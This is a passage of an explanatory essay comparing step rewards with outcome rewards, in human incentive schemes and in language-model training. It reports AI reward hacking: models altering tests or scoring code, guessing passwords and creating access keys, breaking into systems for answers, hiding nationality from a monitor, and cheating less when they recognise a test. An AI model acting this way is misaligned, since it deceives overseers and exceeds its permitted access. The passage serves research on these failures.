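The chance of success is about 1.8% with two months left and about 0.5% with one month left. Halving the time left cuts the chance of success by almost three-quarters but only halves the money available to divert, so at some point diverting it becomes the better choice.

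The buyer could set a deadline for the first breakthrough and cancel the project if the worker hasn't reported one by then. But if the deadline falls three months before the end, a worker without a breakthrough can claim one and divert $30,000. The buyer could instead offer $30,000 to a worker who admits there has been no breakthrough. The worker would then gain nothing by lying, and the buyer would save any cost of running the project for those three months above $30,000.

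Green and Taylor prove that an arrangement with a soft deadline is better still. The buyer guarantees funding until that deadline and then asks for a report. A worker who claims a breakthrough gets a fairly short, fixed time to finish. A worker who admits to no progress goes on probation, during which the buyer may cancel the project at random at any moment until the worker reports a breakthrough. A worker who reports one during probation gets as much time to finish as a worker who reported one at the soft deadline.

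This makes honest reporting the worker's best choice in both situations. A worker who has made the breakthrough wants to report it, because staying on probation risks cancellation. A worker who hasn't made it gains nothing by claiming it, because the short final deadline leaves too little time to make both breakthroughs. Probation also keeps that worker trying, which a payment for admitting failure would not.

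Under this contract, a worker who reports progress gets time to finish but no reward until the project is complete. *Informative Milestones in Experimentation* notes that in other models with a single worker, all payments also come at the end. Green and Taylor can delay payment at no cost because both sides in their model are equally patient and don't mind risk, and because the buyer funds the work throughout. A city could similarly cover the payroll firm's salaries each month and withhold the firm's profit until the system works.

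In the model, the buyer benefits from making progress reports slightly burdensome to submit, for instance by requiring paperwork, and from making the first stage moderately harder than the second. The buyer is worse off if progress is hidden from the worker too.

### A robot that flipped the block

Popov and colleagues (2017) ran into several forms of the problem in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, where they trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking, because an arm that moves at random almost never grasps a brick and stacks it. So they added rewards for earlier stages. At each moment, the arm could earn 0.125 for having its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for having the bricks stacked.

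While designing these rewards, the researchers saw three unexpected failures. In the best known, the arm flipped the brick over and collected the reward for grasping it, because the program measured height from the wrong point on the brick. DeepMind (2020), in a post on about 60 cases of this kind, identifies that point as the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick turns upside down. The arm hadn't reached the grasping stage at all, and a better measurement would have fixed the problem.

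In another failure, the arm did grasp the brick, but in a way that made stacking impossible. The measurement was correct, since the brick was in the air, but the reward didn't distinguish grasps that allowed stacking from those that didn't.

The remaining failure most resembles the payroll firm that stops after its second milestone. The arm held on to the brick and didn't stack it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. Holding the brick earns 0.25 at each moment, and a finished stack earns 1. If a failed attempt drops the brick for good, and we ignore the time it takes to stack, letting go is better than holding on only if the chance of success is above one in four. An arm that has barely begun to learn stacking would have a much lower chance than that.

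The arm had a reason to stop because it kept receiving its early reward for as long as it held the brick. Many milestone rewards are given only once. If a language-model agent keeps such a reward whatever happens next, it loses nothing by continuing, but it can still learn to reach the milestone in a way that doesn't lead to finishing the task.

Suppose an agent has to buy a particular train ticket, and gets a reward of 0.25 for reaching the payment page and 1 more for buying the right ticket. Choosing the first train on the list gets it to the payment page in 90% of attempts but never buys the right ticket, so the average reward is 0.225. Early in training, checking the timetable first gets it to the payment page in only 50% of attempts and to the right ticket in 5%, for an average of 0.125 + 0.05 = 0.175. Training will therefore favour choosing the first train, and the agent will get less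 practice at checking the timetable, which could eventually succeed much more often. If the reward for reaching the payment page were 0.1 instead, choosing the first train would average 0.09 and checking the timetable 0.10, so training would favour checking the timetable.

Reducing the early reward has a drawback when the final result is very hard to reach. When Popov and colleagues added a grasping reward to the stacking reward, their arm learned to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still got no further than grasping. It solved the whole task only when they also rewarded it continuously for moving closer to the brick and then for carrying the brick closer to the stacking position.

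They also found a way to train the arm without step rewards. They started some attempts partway through the task, instead of always with both bricks on the table, at points taken from a controller that could already do it. From some of those starting points, the arm was close enough to success to find it by trial and error. With a reward only for the finished stack, it learned the task reliably in every training run, using the equivalent of less than an hour's practice on 16 simulated robots. Starting some attempts with the brick already in the gripper wasn't enough. The more successful method needs a person or another program that can already get at least partway through the task, but it helps the learner with the early stages without rewarding it for reaching them.

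## How rewards for the whole outcome are gamed

When Popov and colleagues rewarded their robot arm only for the finished stack, it could not earn reward for grasping alone. Outcome rewards also usually give no credit for extra steps or a promising start. But whoever sets the reward still has to decide when and how to measure the result, and whoever does the work can often influence both.

### Closing a sale at the right time

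Salespeople whose pay jumps at a target, like the one with the $1,000 bonus, can gain by moving a sale from one period to another. Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, found signs of this in manufacturing. Firms sold more at the end of their fiscal year, and less at the beginning, than in the middle. Firms end their fiscal years in different months, so this pattern is separate from ordinary seasonal changes in sales. Prices also varied with the fiscal year. But firm-wide totals can't show which sales moved or what moving them cost.

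Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, estimated the cost at a leading vendor of business software. The vendor paid an accelerating commission, whose rate rose as a salesperson sold more. Suppose the rate is 2% on the first $1 million of sales in a quarter and 10% after that. A salesperson who has already sold $1 million has a customer who plans to spend $500,000 early next quarter. If the customer signs then, the salesperson earns 2% of $500,000, or $10,000. If a 20% discount persuades the customer to sign now, the salesperson earns 10% of $400,000, or $40,000. The salesperson gains $30,000, and the vendor gives up $100,000 of revenue on a deal it would have won anyway.

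At a flat 5%, the discount would cut the commission from $25,000 to $20,000, so nobody would offer it just to change the date of a sale. Holmström and Milgrom's 1987 result on linear pay would suggest the same. Larkin found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when they had a financial incentive to close a deal, and that this mispricing cost the vendor 6% to 8% of its revenue. These sales were real, unlike the empty accounts at Wells Fargo, so checking more strictly that each sale was genuine wouldn't have prevented the loss.

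Managers can also adjust their subordinates' targets. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to their own quotas. Such a manager has a personal reason to keep a weak salesperson and lower that person's quota, perhaps because a few more sales from anyone on the team could be enough to meet the manager's quota. Benson estimated that this motive explained 13–15% of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

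The timing of an outcome reward can change how much people game it. Pierce's *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* describes a field experiment at 294 car dealerships. Some received their sales bonuses in advance and had to return them if they missed their targets, while others received them afterwards. The bonuses were the same size in both groups and depended on the same results. Prepayment reduced sales by an estimated 5%, which cost $45 million in revenue over four months, and Pierce attributes such losses to stronger incentives for gaming. A language model's total reward would be the same under either schedule, so this effect probably doesn't carry over to AI training.

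### Choosing whom to help and when to measure

In the 1980s and 1990s, the US government judged local job-training agencies partly by how many trainees had a job on the day they officially left the programme. The agencies had some freedom to choose that day, and those that did well received bonuses.

Suppose 100 people finish their training and 55 of them have jobs. Over the next three months, 10 of those 55 lose their jobs and 20 of the others find one. An agency that measures everyone at the end of training reports 55 people in work, and one that measures everyone three months later reports 65. An agency can report 75, without changing anyone's chances of work, if it ends the enrolment of the employed trainees at once and keeps the others enrolled until they find a job. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found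 that agencies timed trainees' exits to increase their awards, and that the practice made the training less effective.

The UK's Work Programme, which began in 2011, paid providers mainly for getting long-term unemployed people into lasting jobs. Its evaluation found that providers neglected the people who were hardest to help. Suppose a provider earns £4,000 for each lasting job. Spending £500 on someone pays off only if it raises their chance of a lasting job by more than 12.5 percentage points. If a person with a serious illness needs £3,000 of support for the same improvement, the provider would lose money by helping them.

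The government offered higher payments for groups it expected to be harder to place. This helps only partly, because every group contains easier and harder cases, and providers know more about them than the government does. A fee for each meeting would have given providers a reason to see everyone, though it might have encouraged meetings that helped nobody.

In AI training, the designer normally chooses the problems, so a model has less chance to pick easy ones. But Rahman and colleagues' model did something similar when it added an unrelated problem it could solve and received credit for that one.

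### Getting at the test

A model that writes and runs software can sometimes access the test that grades it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases of models exploiting this access. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, gave models from several developers programming and AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Some models altered the tests or the scoring code. Others found an existing answer that the scoring system used to check their work and submitted it as their own.

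OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of its runs on a broad set of software tasks. On a set of AI research tasks the rate was roughly 30%, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could read the entire scoring program on the research tasks, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. The research tasks may also have been harder. The true rates are probably higher, since each of METR's two ways of finding suspicious runs missed cases that the other caught.

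Ignorance of what the user wanted doesn't explain much of this. After o3 produced one cheating plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. METR also tried adding instructions to one task, with 20 runs for each version. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results, shown here as numbers of runs:

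| Instruction added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods that the designer likely intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support medical research | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, differences of two or three could easily be chance, but none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour. METR also paid people to do its tasks, with higher pay for better scores, and knew of only one person who had cheated in this way. This comparison makes people look somewhat more honest than they were, because they could cheat in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally did.

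No reward depended on METR's tests, but o3 cheated on them anyway. METR takes this as evidence of what the model learned during training, where similar cheating was presumably rewarded.

### What training on outcomes can teach

Companies rarely publish enough about their training to check that explanation. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a clear case. In part of its training, the model carried out tasks on simulated computers. A small fraction of these tasks started at a login screen, but the model had no valid password. Attempts that got past the screen scored better, so training encouraged the model to guess passwords and, in more extreme cases, to create new access keys for itself.

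Rewarding the finished task unintentionally rewarded whatever had led to it, including guessing credentials. Anthropic then tested its models on simulated computers that hadn't shown this fault in training. Every model tried to guess credentials in every run, and in around 20% of runs Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the restrictions. Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

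Rogero reports that OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, set up conflicts between a user's instructions and what a grader would reward. They found that o3 increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. When the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models blocked one route to the answers, its agents tried other commands to get around the block.

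Learning to cheat on training tasks may change how models behave elsewhere. Anthropic found in a November 2025 study, which Rogero summarises, that models that learned to cheat in training also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. RLHF afterwards removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), another Anthropic study in August 2026 found that cheating learned in training led to more serious misbehaviour.

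Telling the model during training that cheating was allowed reduced the effect of cheating on its other behaviour. A model that cheats with permission is following its instructions, so rewarding the cheating doesn't also reinforce disobedience. Rogero notes that researchers have a poor understanding of why this works and have found gaps in the method. The model also still learns to exploit the test, which was the original problem.

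### How often newer models cheat

The 2026 evidence is mixed, partly because testers use very different tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks in July. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. The same month, OpenAI models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data, apparently to find answers to a test. Rogero also cites an audit of Claude Opus 4.8's successful fixes on a software benchmark, which classified 63% as retrieved from a known solution rather than worked out.

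On the other hand, Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent model. The latest independent comparison also found low rates for some models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from a company that tests AI safety, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Results for some of the 20 models were:

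| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Some of the cases Gray Swan counts have little to do with fooling a test. For example, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

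Low rates of cheating can also depend on whether a model knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment, which they call very tentative, that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs. When one added line said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate will understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

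These figures come from finished models trained with several kinds of reward, so they can't show how much of the cheating came from outcome rewards. But the wide range suggests that training on automatic checks doesn't have to produce a model that cheats half the time.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model rewarded only for its final answer can get full reward despite bad reasoning, even without tampering with the test. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with this kind of reward, then sorted the reasoning faults behind its correct answers into six types.

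Some faults were ordinary shortcuts, such as checking a rule for a few numbers and declaring it true for all numbers. Others were coincidences, such as crossing out both sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, which happens to be right. In the strangest type, which Mang and colleagues call Miracle Steps, the correct answer suddenly appeared after confused working, with no derivation. These made up 21 of the 131 faults they counted.

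To find out where such answers came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps and 63% of those with other faults. Answers in the AIME competition, one of the four sources of problems, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. The model had probably seen some of the problems and answers in its earlier training. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is a correlation and that educated guessing may also contribute.

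Larger models did better, but they too reached some correct answers through faulty reasoning. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only in this way, faulty reasoning lay behind 4 of 29 correct answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 and 12 of 25 from the company's smaller o4-mini. Those rates don't apply to mathematics in general, because Mang and colleagues chose the problems for their tendency to produce this fault.

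They then trained the small model with a different reward. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and a separate reward model used that scheme to score each solution from 0 to 10. The table compares the two versions on the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The last row shows the count of Miracle Steps in a wider sample of solutions.

| | Reward for the final answer | Reward from the marking scheme |
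|---|---|---|
| Problems with at least one correct answer | About 58% | About 84% |
| Problems with at least one correct answer and valid reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |
| Solutions with Miracle Steps | 175 | 50 |

The model trained on final answers never produced a valid solution to more than half of the problems it seemed to have solved. The marking scheme reduced most of the serious faults, but slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118 as the solutions became longer and more detailed.

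Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged which reasoning was valid, so it helped set both the reward and the final test. A manual check found no sign that it favoured the model trained on its marking schemes. It is harder to rule out that the gain came more from Gemini's ability as a judge than from the marking schemes.

The marking scheme gave the whole solution one score, so it was still an outcome reward, like Rahman and colleagues' verdict-only reward. The improvement is therefore better evidence for measuring outcomes more thoroughly than for rewarding each step.

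If a user needs only the answer, one the model remembered is as useful as one it worked out. On a new problem, though, the model has no answer to remember and may have had less practice at working one out.

### Approving an action before its result is known

The schemes that are hardest to catch take several actions, each of which can look harmless. Suppose the city lets the payroll firm write the acceptance test for its own system. The firm writes a test that covers only staff on fixed salaries, then delivers software that can't handle overtime. The test contains no errors and the software passes it, so an inspector who checks each one separately may find no mistakes.

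Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make the strongest case for step rewards as a defence against such schemes. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an action with its own reward and every later one:

$$r_i + r_{i+1} + \dots + r_T$$

Under MONA, training credits the action only with

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

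where $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^{A}$ is the approval of an overseer, who can be a person or another model. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows. So the training looks only one step ahead, and any long-term planning has to come from the overseer's predictions.

Suppose a model first writes a test and then writes code that has to pass it. An overseer scores the test, and the code earns the share of the test that it passes:

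| Test the model writes | Overseer's score | Later reward for the code | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Too easy | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training favours the easy test because the code then gets a higher reward. MONA doesn't count that later reward towards the test, so it favours the thorough one. If the overseer missed the difference and gave both tests 0.9, MONA would favour neither, while ordinary training would favour the easy test even more strongly. The overseer therefore doesn't have to detect the scheme. The model is still rewarded when its code passes the test, so it still learns to program.

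Farquhar and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model trained with MONA has an incentive to influence the present situation and the reward and approval for its current action, but not later situations or rewards. Ordinary training gives it an incentive to influence those too. A model trained with MONA still has an incentive to impress the overseer, and it could still carry out a scheme out of habits from earlier training.

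### MONA's three test environments

In the first environment, which is close to the example above, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests from a description of a programming problem, then wrote code that had to pass them. Another language model checked whether the tests were correct but not how much they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass, sometimes because every test had the same expected output. It received more measured reward than the MONA model, but its code did worse on a separate set of good tests.

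The second environment used invented loan applications. The model rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject the loan. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

With ordinary training, the model stopped triggering the monitor but scored higher than was possible without using nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's performance fell sharply, which confirmed that nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA model scored about as well as possible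 without using nationality, and the change did not affect its performance.

The third was a simple grid game with two blocks, a hole and a camera. Pushing a block into the hole earned 1 point, and the game ended when the camera detected this. A program that planned far enough ahead used one block to cover the camera, then pushed both into the hole and earned 2 points. With MONA, it pushed in one block as intended.

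In each environment, both methods used the same rewards, including those for individual steps. The ordinary models still gamed the task, so step rewards alone weren't enough to prevent it. MONA prevented the schemes by stopping later rewards from counting towards earlier actions. This conflicts with the usual purpose of step rewards, which is to help a model reach a final outcome it is also rewarded for.

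It also excludes some popular step rewards. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's prediction with an actual result. A fixed copy of a model made the loan decision from the rewritten text. The hidden signals returned, because a summary that hinted at nationality led the fixed model to better-scoring decisions. The labels used to train Gao and colleagues' PRM also depended on how a model's continuations turned out.

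### The price of relying on an overseer

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. Some of the lost reward would have come from schemes, and some from good plans that the overseer couldn't recognise. Their example of a good plan is a move by AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and only later saw that it was brilliant, so an overseer would have been unlikely to approve it in advance.

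The rules of Go determine who wins, so the outcome measure is perfect and there is little reason to accept this drawback. MONA makes more sense when the final measure is easy to game and the overseer can judge individual steps well. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the models of the time and recommended improving monitoring and fixing faulty rewards instead. They proposed it for later systems whose schemes people might not be able to detect.

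The overseer's predictions don't have to be perfect. In the grid game, Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval scores and let training count rewards more than one step ahead. With larger errors, the program needed to look further ahead to do the task well, but looking too far ahead brought back the camera trick. Even with large errors, some intermediate distance gave good performance without the trick. A designer would have to find that distance without always being able to tell when the model was cheating.

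MONA does not protect against cheating that takes only one step. In the coding environment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. A designer can make each step small enough for the overseer to judge reliably, but a model trained with MONA could still exploit the overseer's mistakes, just as Tiwari and colleagues' models exploited their PRMs.

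## Experiments that compare the two kinds of reward directly

Direct comparisons of step and outcome rewards use the same task with different rewards, unlike MONA, which only changes which of a task's existing rewards count towards each action. Economists have run direct comparisons with schoolchildren and medical staff, and AI researchers have run them with language models on mathematics and code. Few of these studies measured gaming as well as performance, and in most of them the two rewards differed in more than timing.

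### Paying pupils for books or for scores

Studies of human workers usually compare pay for inputs (what a worker does) with pay for outputs (the results). *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports randomised experiments with both in US city schools. The experiments covered about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools and paid out $9.4 million.

In Dallas, second graders could earn $2 for each book they read, up to 20 books a semester, if they scored at least 80% on a short computer quiz about the book. Fryer randomly picked 21 of the 42 participating schools to offer the money. In New York, fourth and seventh graders in 63 of 121 schools earned money for their scores on ten tests during the school year. A fourth grader got $5 for finishing a test and $25 for a perfect score, with pay rising linearly in between. In Chicago, ninth graders earned money every five weeks for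 their grades in five core courses.

Fryer then looked at separate achievement tests that carried no payment. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets:

| City | What earned money | Effect on reading | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas, second grade | Books read | 0.012 (0.069) | 0.079 (0.086) |
| New York, seventh grade | Test scores | −0.031 (0.037) | 0.004 (0.017) |

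None of these effects is distinguishable from zero, and Chicago's payments had no effect on achievement tests either. The 95% range for New York mathematics runs from about −0.03 to +0.04, so paying for scores almost certainly did very little there. The range for Dallas reading is wider, from −0.12 to +0.15, so that experiment was too small to tell whether paying for books did noticeable good, noticeable harm or neither.

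Dallas pupils who took the tests in English did respond clearly, gaining 0.173 standard deviations in reading. Those in bilingual classes lost 0.118, though that estimate is imprecise, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the average. Fryer found no significant differences between subgroups in New York or Chicago.

In an earlier working paper with the same title, which covered more than 250 schools, Fryer (2010) concluded that incentives raised achievement when they rewarded inputs but not when they rewarded output. He doesn't repeat this claim in the published article, and he urges readers not to draw general conclusions from these schemes. His caution seems right, because he randomised which schools paid pupils, not which kind of payment a school offered. Dallas and New York also differed in the pupils' ages and the sums on offer, so either could explain a difference in their results.

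New York may not have paid for an outcome, because the ten tests came during the year and pupils earned nothing for the final achievement test. *Vertical versus Horizontal Incentives in Education* (Fryer, Devi and Holden, 2016), which covers a later experiment in 84 schools, lists interim tests among the inputs that Washington pupils could earn money for, along with attendance, homework and wearing a uniform.

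The Dallas pupils took their quizzes in the school library and had one attempt at each, which made cheating harder, but they could still have gamed the reward by picking short, easy books at their reading level. The average pupil earned $13.81, the payment for about seven books out of a possible 40. Fryer couldn't count the books read in the unpaid schools, so some of this money may have gone to children who would have read the same books anyway.

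In New York, the payments didn't raise even the scores that pupils were paid for, so there was no inflated measure. Chicago's results look a little more like gaming. Grades rose by 0.093 standard deviations, which is only marginally significant, while scores on achievement tests didn't change. Pupils might have found ways to please their teachers without learning more, or they might have learned things that the achievement tests didn't cover.

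Fryer suggests that paying for results can fail even without gaming, because pupils may not know how to turn effort into a higher score. A child who wants the $25 has to work out which habits lead to better marks, whereas a child who wants $2 only has to read a book. Outcome rewards create the same credit assignment problem for language models.

### Paying for care or for healthy patients

In *Different Strokes for Different Folks?*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2021) offered maternity care providers in India either input contracts, which paid them for following guidelines, or output contracts, which paid them for their patients' health. They observed and verified both the care and the results.

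The two contracts achieved comparable reductions in postpartum haemorrhage, which is severe bleeding after birth. But the payments for health were four times as large as the payments for care, so preventing each case cost roughly four times as much under the contract that paid for health. That ratio excludes the cost of checking, and finding out what a provider did during a delivery may cost more than recording whether the patient bled.

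The extra money under the output contract probably compensates providers for risk, because a provider who does everything right can still have a patient who bleeds badly.

An output contract, which pays for results, leaves the provider free to depart from the guidelines when something else would work better. Mohanan and colleagues expected this freedom to be worth more to skilled providers. Under the input contract, providers performed equally well whatever their qualifications. Mohanan and colleagues say only that providers with advanced qualifications may have done better under the output contract.

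Maternity care is well suited to paying providers for individual steps because medical guidelines already identify steps that prevent harm, and the researchers could verify that providers had taken them. Medicare had neither advantage when it paid according to the number of therapy visits, since it paid for visits whether or not the patient needed them.

### Paying per test or only for a perfect program

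Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode, and tracked how often it cheated under two different rewards. With the sparse reward, a program earned 3 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise. With the dense reward, it earned a share of the points in proportion to the tests it passed.

The researchers had deliberately left a loophole. The model could write its own version of the function that ran the tests and so avoid having its program evaluated. They repeated each training setup ten times, with the problems in a different order each time. With the sparse reward and no monitoring, the model learned to use the loophole in every run.

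The dense reward slightly delayed the spread of hacking, but not by a statistically significant amount. The models discovered the trick no later than without it, but the trick took longer to spread from the first few programs to most of them. Hacking ended up at about the same level, and the programs that the densely rewarded models wrote at the end were slightly better.

Wong and colleagues explain the delay by how much credit the first hacks received. Suppose that 15 honest programs all fail a hard problem and a sixteenth replaces the tests. With all-or-nothing credit, the sixteenth earns 3 points and the rest earn 0. Training compares each program with its group, using the same kind of formula as DeepSeek, and gives the cheating program an advantage of about 3.9. If the reward is instead dense, and five of the honest programs pass no tests, five pass a third and five pass two thirds, they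 earn 0, 1 and 2 points respectively. The cheating program still earns 3 points but stands out less, so its advantage falls to about 2.0.

Partial credit slows the spread of the trick, but training still reinforces it because its advantage of 2.0 remains the highest in the group.

Giving the model easier problems worked better. When Wong and colleagues replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, raising the share the untrained model could solve from 20% to 49%, only 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in hacking. Hacking also started about 70 training steps later. An honest program that passes every test earns as much reward as a cheating one, whereas a failed program with partial credit always earns less.

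The dense reward made so little difference because the model could defeat both rewards in the same way, by replacing all of the tests at once. Dividing the points among many tests doesn't prevent this. *VeriGate* describes outcome rewards as difficult to hack when the verifier is trustworthy, but here the model could replace the verifier.

A different loophole might have made one reward easier to game than the other. For example, many programming problems have a yes-or-no answer. A program that always prints "no" might pass half the tests and earn 1.5 points under the dense reward without solving the problem, but it would earn nothing if the reward required a perfect score.

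The experiment also doesn't test step rewards, because rewarding each passed test gives partial credit for a finished program, and the model wrote no reasoning beforehand to score. The classroom equivalent would be New York's payments, which rose linearly with test scores, rather than the $2 paid per book.

Two of the densely rewarded runs, one with the loophole and one without, also broke down. The model's answers suddenly grew until every one hit the length limit, and the model stopped solving problems. Of the project's 670 training runs, 12 broke down in some way, and the other ten all involved a penalty from a monitor.

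The likely cause is again the comparison within groups. A program that passes half the tests on an easy problem can score far below its group's average, while a broken, rambling answer to a problem that no attempt can solve may score close to average. Training then discourages the half-working program more than the broken answer. The training method also spreads an answer's penalty across its tokens, so each token in a very long answer gets a smaller penalty. Wong and colleagues think this mattered less than the group comparison, because they saw no such breakdowns with ordinary all-or-nothing rewards.

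Wong and colleagues count breakdowns together with hacking in their statistics. This grouping makes sense for the monitored runs, where the model avoided penalties by writing empty programs. But the two long-answer runs earned very little reward, so they look more like training failures than gaming.

### Checking each step against a worked solution

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, did score the steps. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that come with worked solutions. A program compared each of the model's calculations with those in the worked solution, and the step reward was the proportion that matched. The outcome reward was 1 for the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The reward for an answer mixed the two:

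$$R = \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{total steps}} + (1-\lambda)\cdot R_{\text{outcome}}$$

They also subtracted a penalty when an answer had more than one and a half times as many steps as the worked solution.

This design removes one of the usual difficulties in comparing the two kinds of reward. An automatic check set both, so a learned model's errors can't explain the results. They trained one model at each of five values of $\lambda$ and examined the reasoning of three of them on 45 problems:

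| Weight on steps ($\lambda$) | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems | Answers with valid reasoning | Average difference in length from the worked solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (steps only) | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 steps |
| 0.9 | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| 0.5 | 57.4% | – | – |
| 0.1 | 49.3% | – | – |
| 0 (outcome only) | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 steps |

The model trained only with step rewards got the most answers right, beating the outcome-only model by almost 10 percentage points. But it had the least valid reasoning and strayed furthest from the expected length. In their abstract, Palandye and colleagues credit step rewards with more valid steps and lengths closer to the worked solutions. This contradicts both their own table and their description of the step-only model's answers as wordy, with repeated steps and detours.

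The step-only model's long answers and repeated steps look like padding, but they may just be rambling that the reward failed to discourage. Padding meant to game the proportion of steps that earned credit should have raised it, yet on the 45 problems that proportion was 64% for the step-only model and 77% for the outcome-only model. Rahman and colleagues did find padding when they rewarded a similar proportion.

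The accuracy figures are also tentative because Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once. They warn that the 10-point gap is indicative and not statistically confirmed. The model with a small step reward ($\lambda = 0.1$) did worse than the one with no step reward. They interpret this as a conflict between the two signals, but the drop might not appear in a second run.

If the gap is real, the step reward may have done better mainly because it gave the model more information. A worked solution contains several correct numbers, and the last is usually the answer, so the step reward probably included most of what the outcome reward measured. It could also teach the model something from an attempt that went wrong at the end. That would matter most for a weak model, whose final answers often earn no reward. However, few real tasks come with a worked solution for every problem, and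 a model would lose credit for using a valid method that differed from the worked solution.

More weight on steps isn't always better. *SCRIBE* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model that uses tools, and varied the weight on its process reward while keeping all other settings the same:

| Test | Weight of 0.1 on steps | Weight of 0.3 | Weight of 0.5 | Weight of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 92.1 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 82.7 |
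| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 51.7 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 33.4 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 33.3 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 29.9 |

Here a weight of 0.3 was best on all three tests and 0.7 was worst on all three. The results measure performance, so they don't show whether the model at 0.7 was gaming its step scores or getting too little guidance about the final answer. The study also had no run without a step reward. The two studies used different models, tasks and ways of scoring steps, so neither weight is a good general rule.

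### Step scores that change during training

Gao and colleagues' model learned to pad its answers while the PRM that scored them stayed the same. Developers could keep correcting the PRM as the model changes, but this would be expensive because someone would have to label the steps in each new batch of answers.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, found a way to do it without step labels. Their method, PRIME, starts with two copies of the same language model. One copy stays fixed. The policy writes four answers to each problem, an automatic check marks them, and training adjusts the other copy to predict those marks. The score for a token $y_t$ is then

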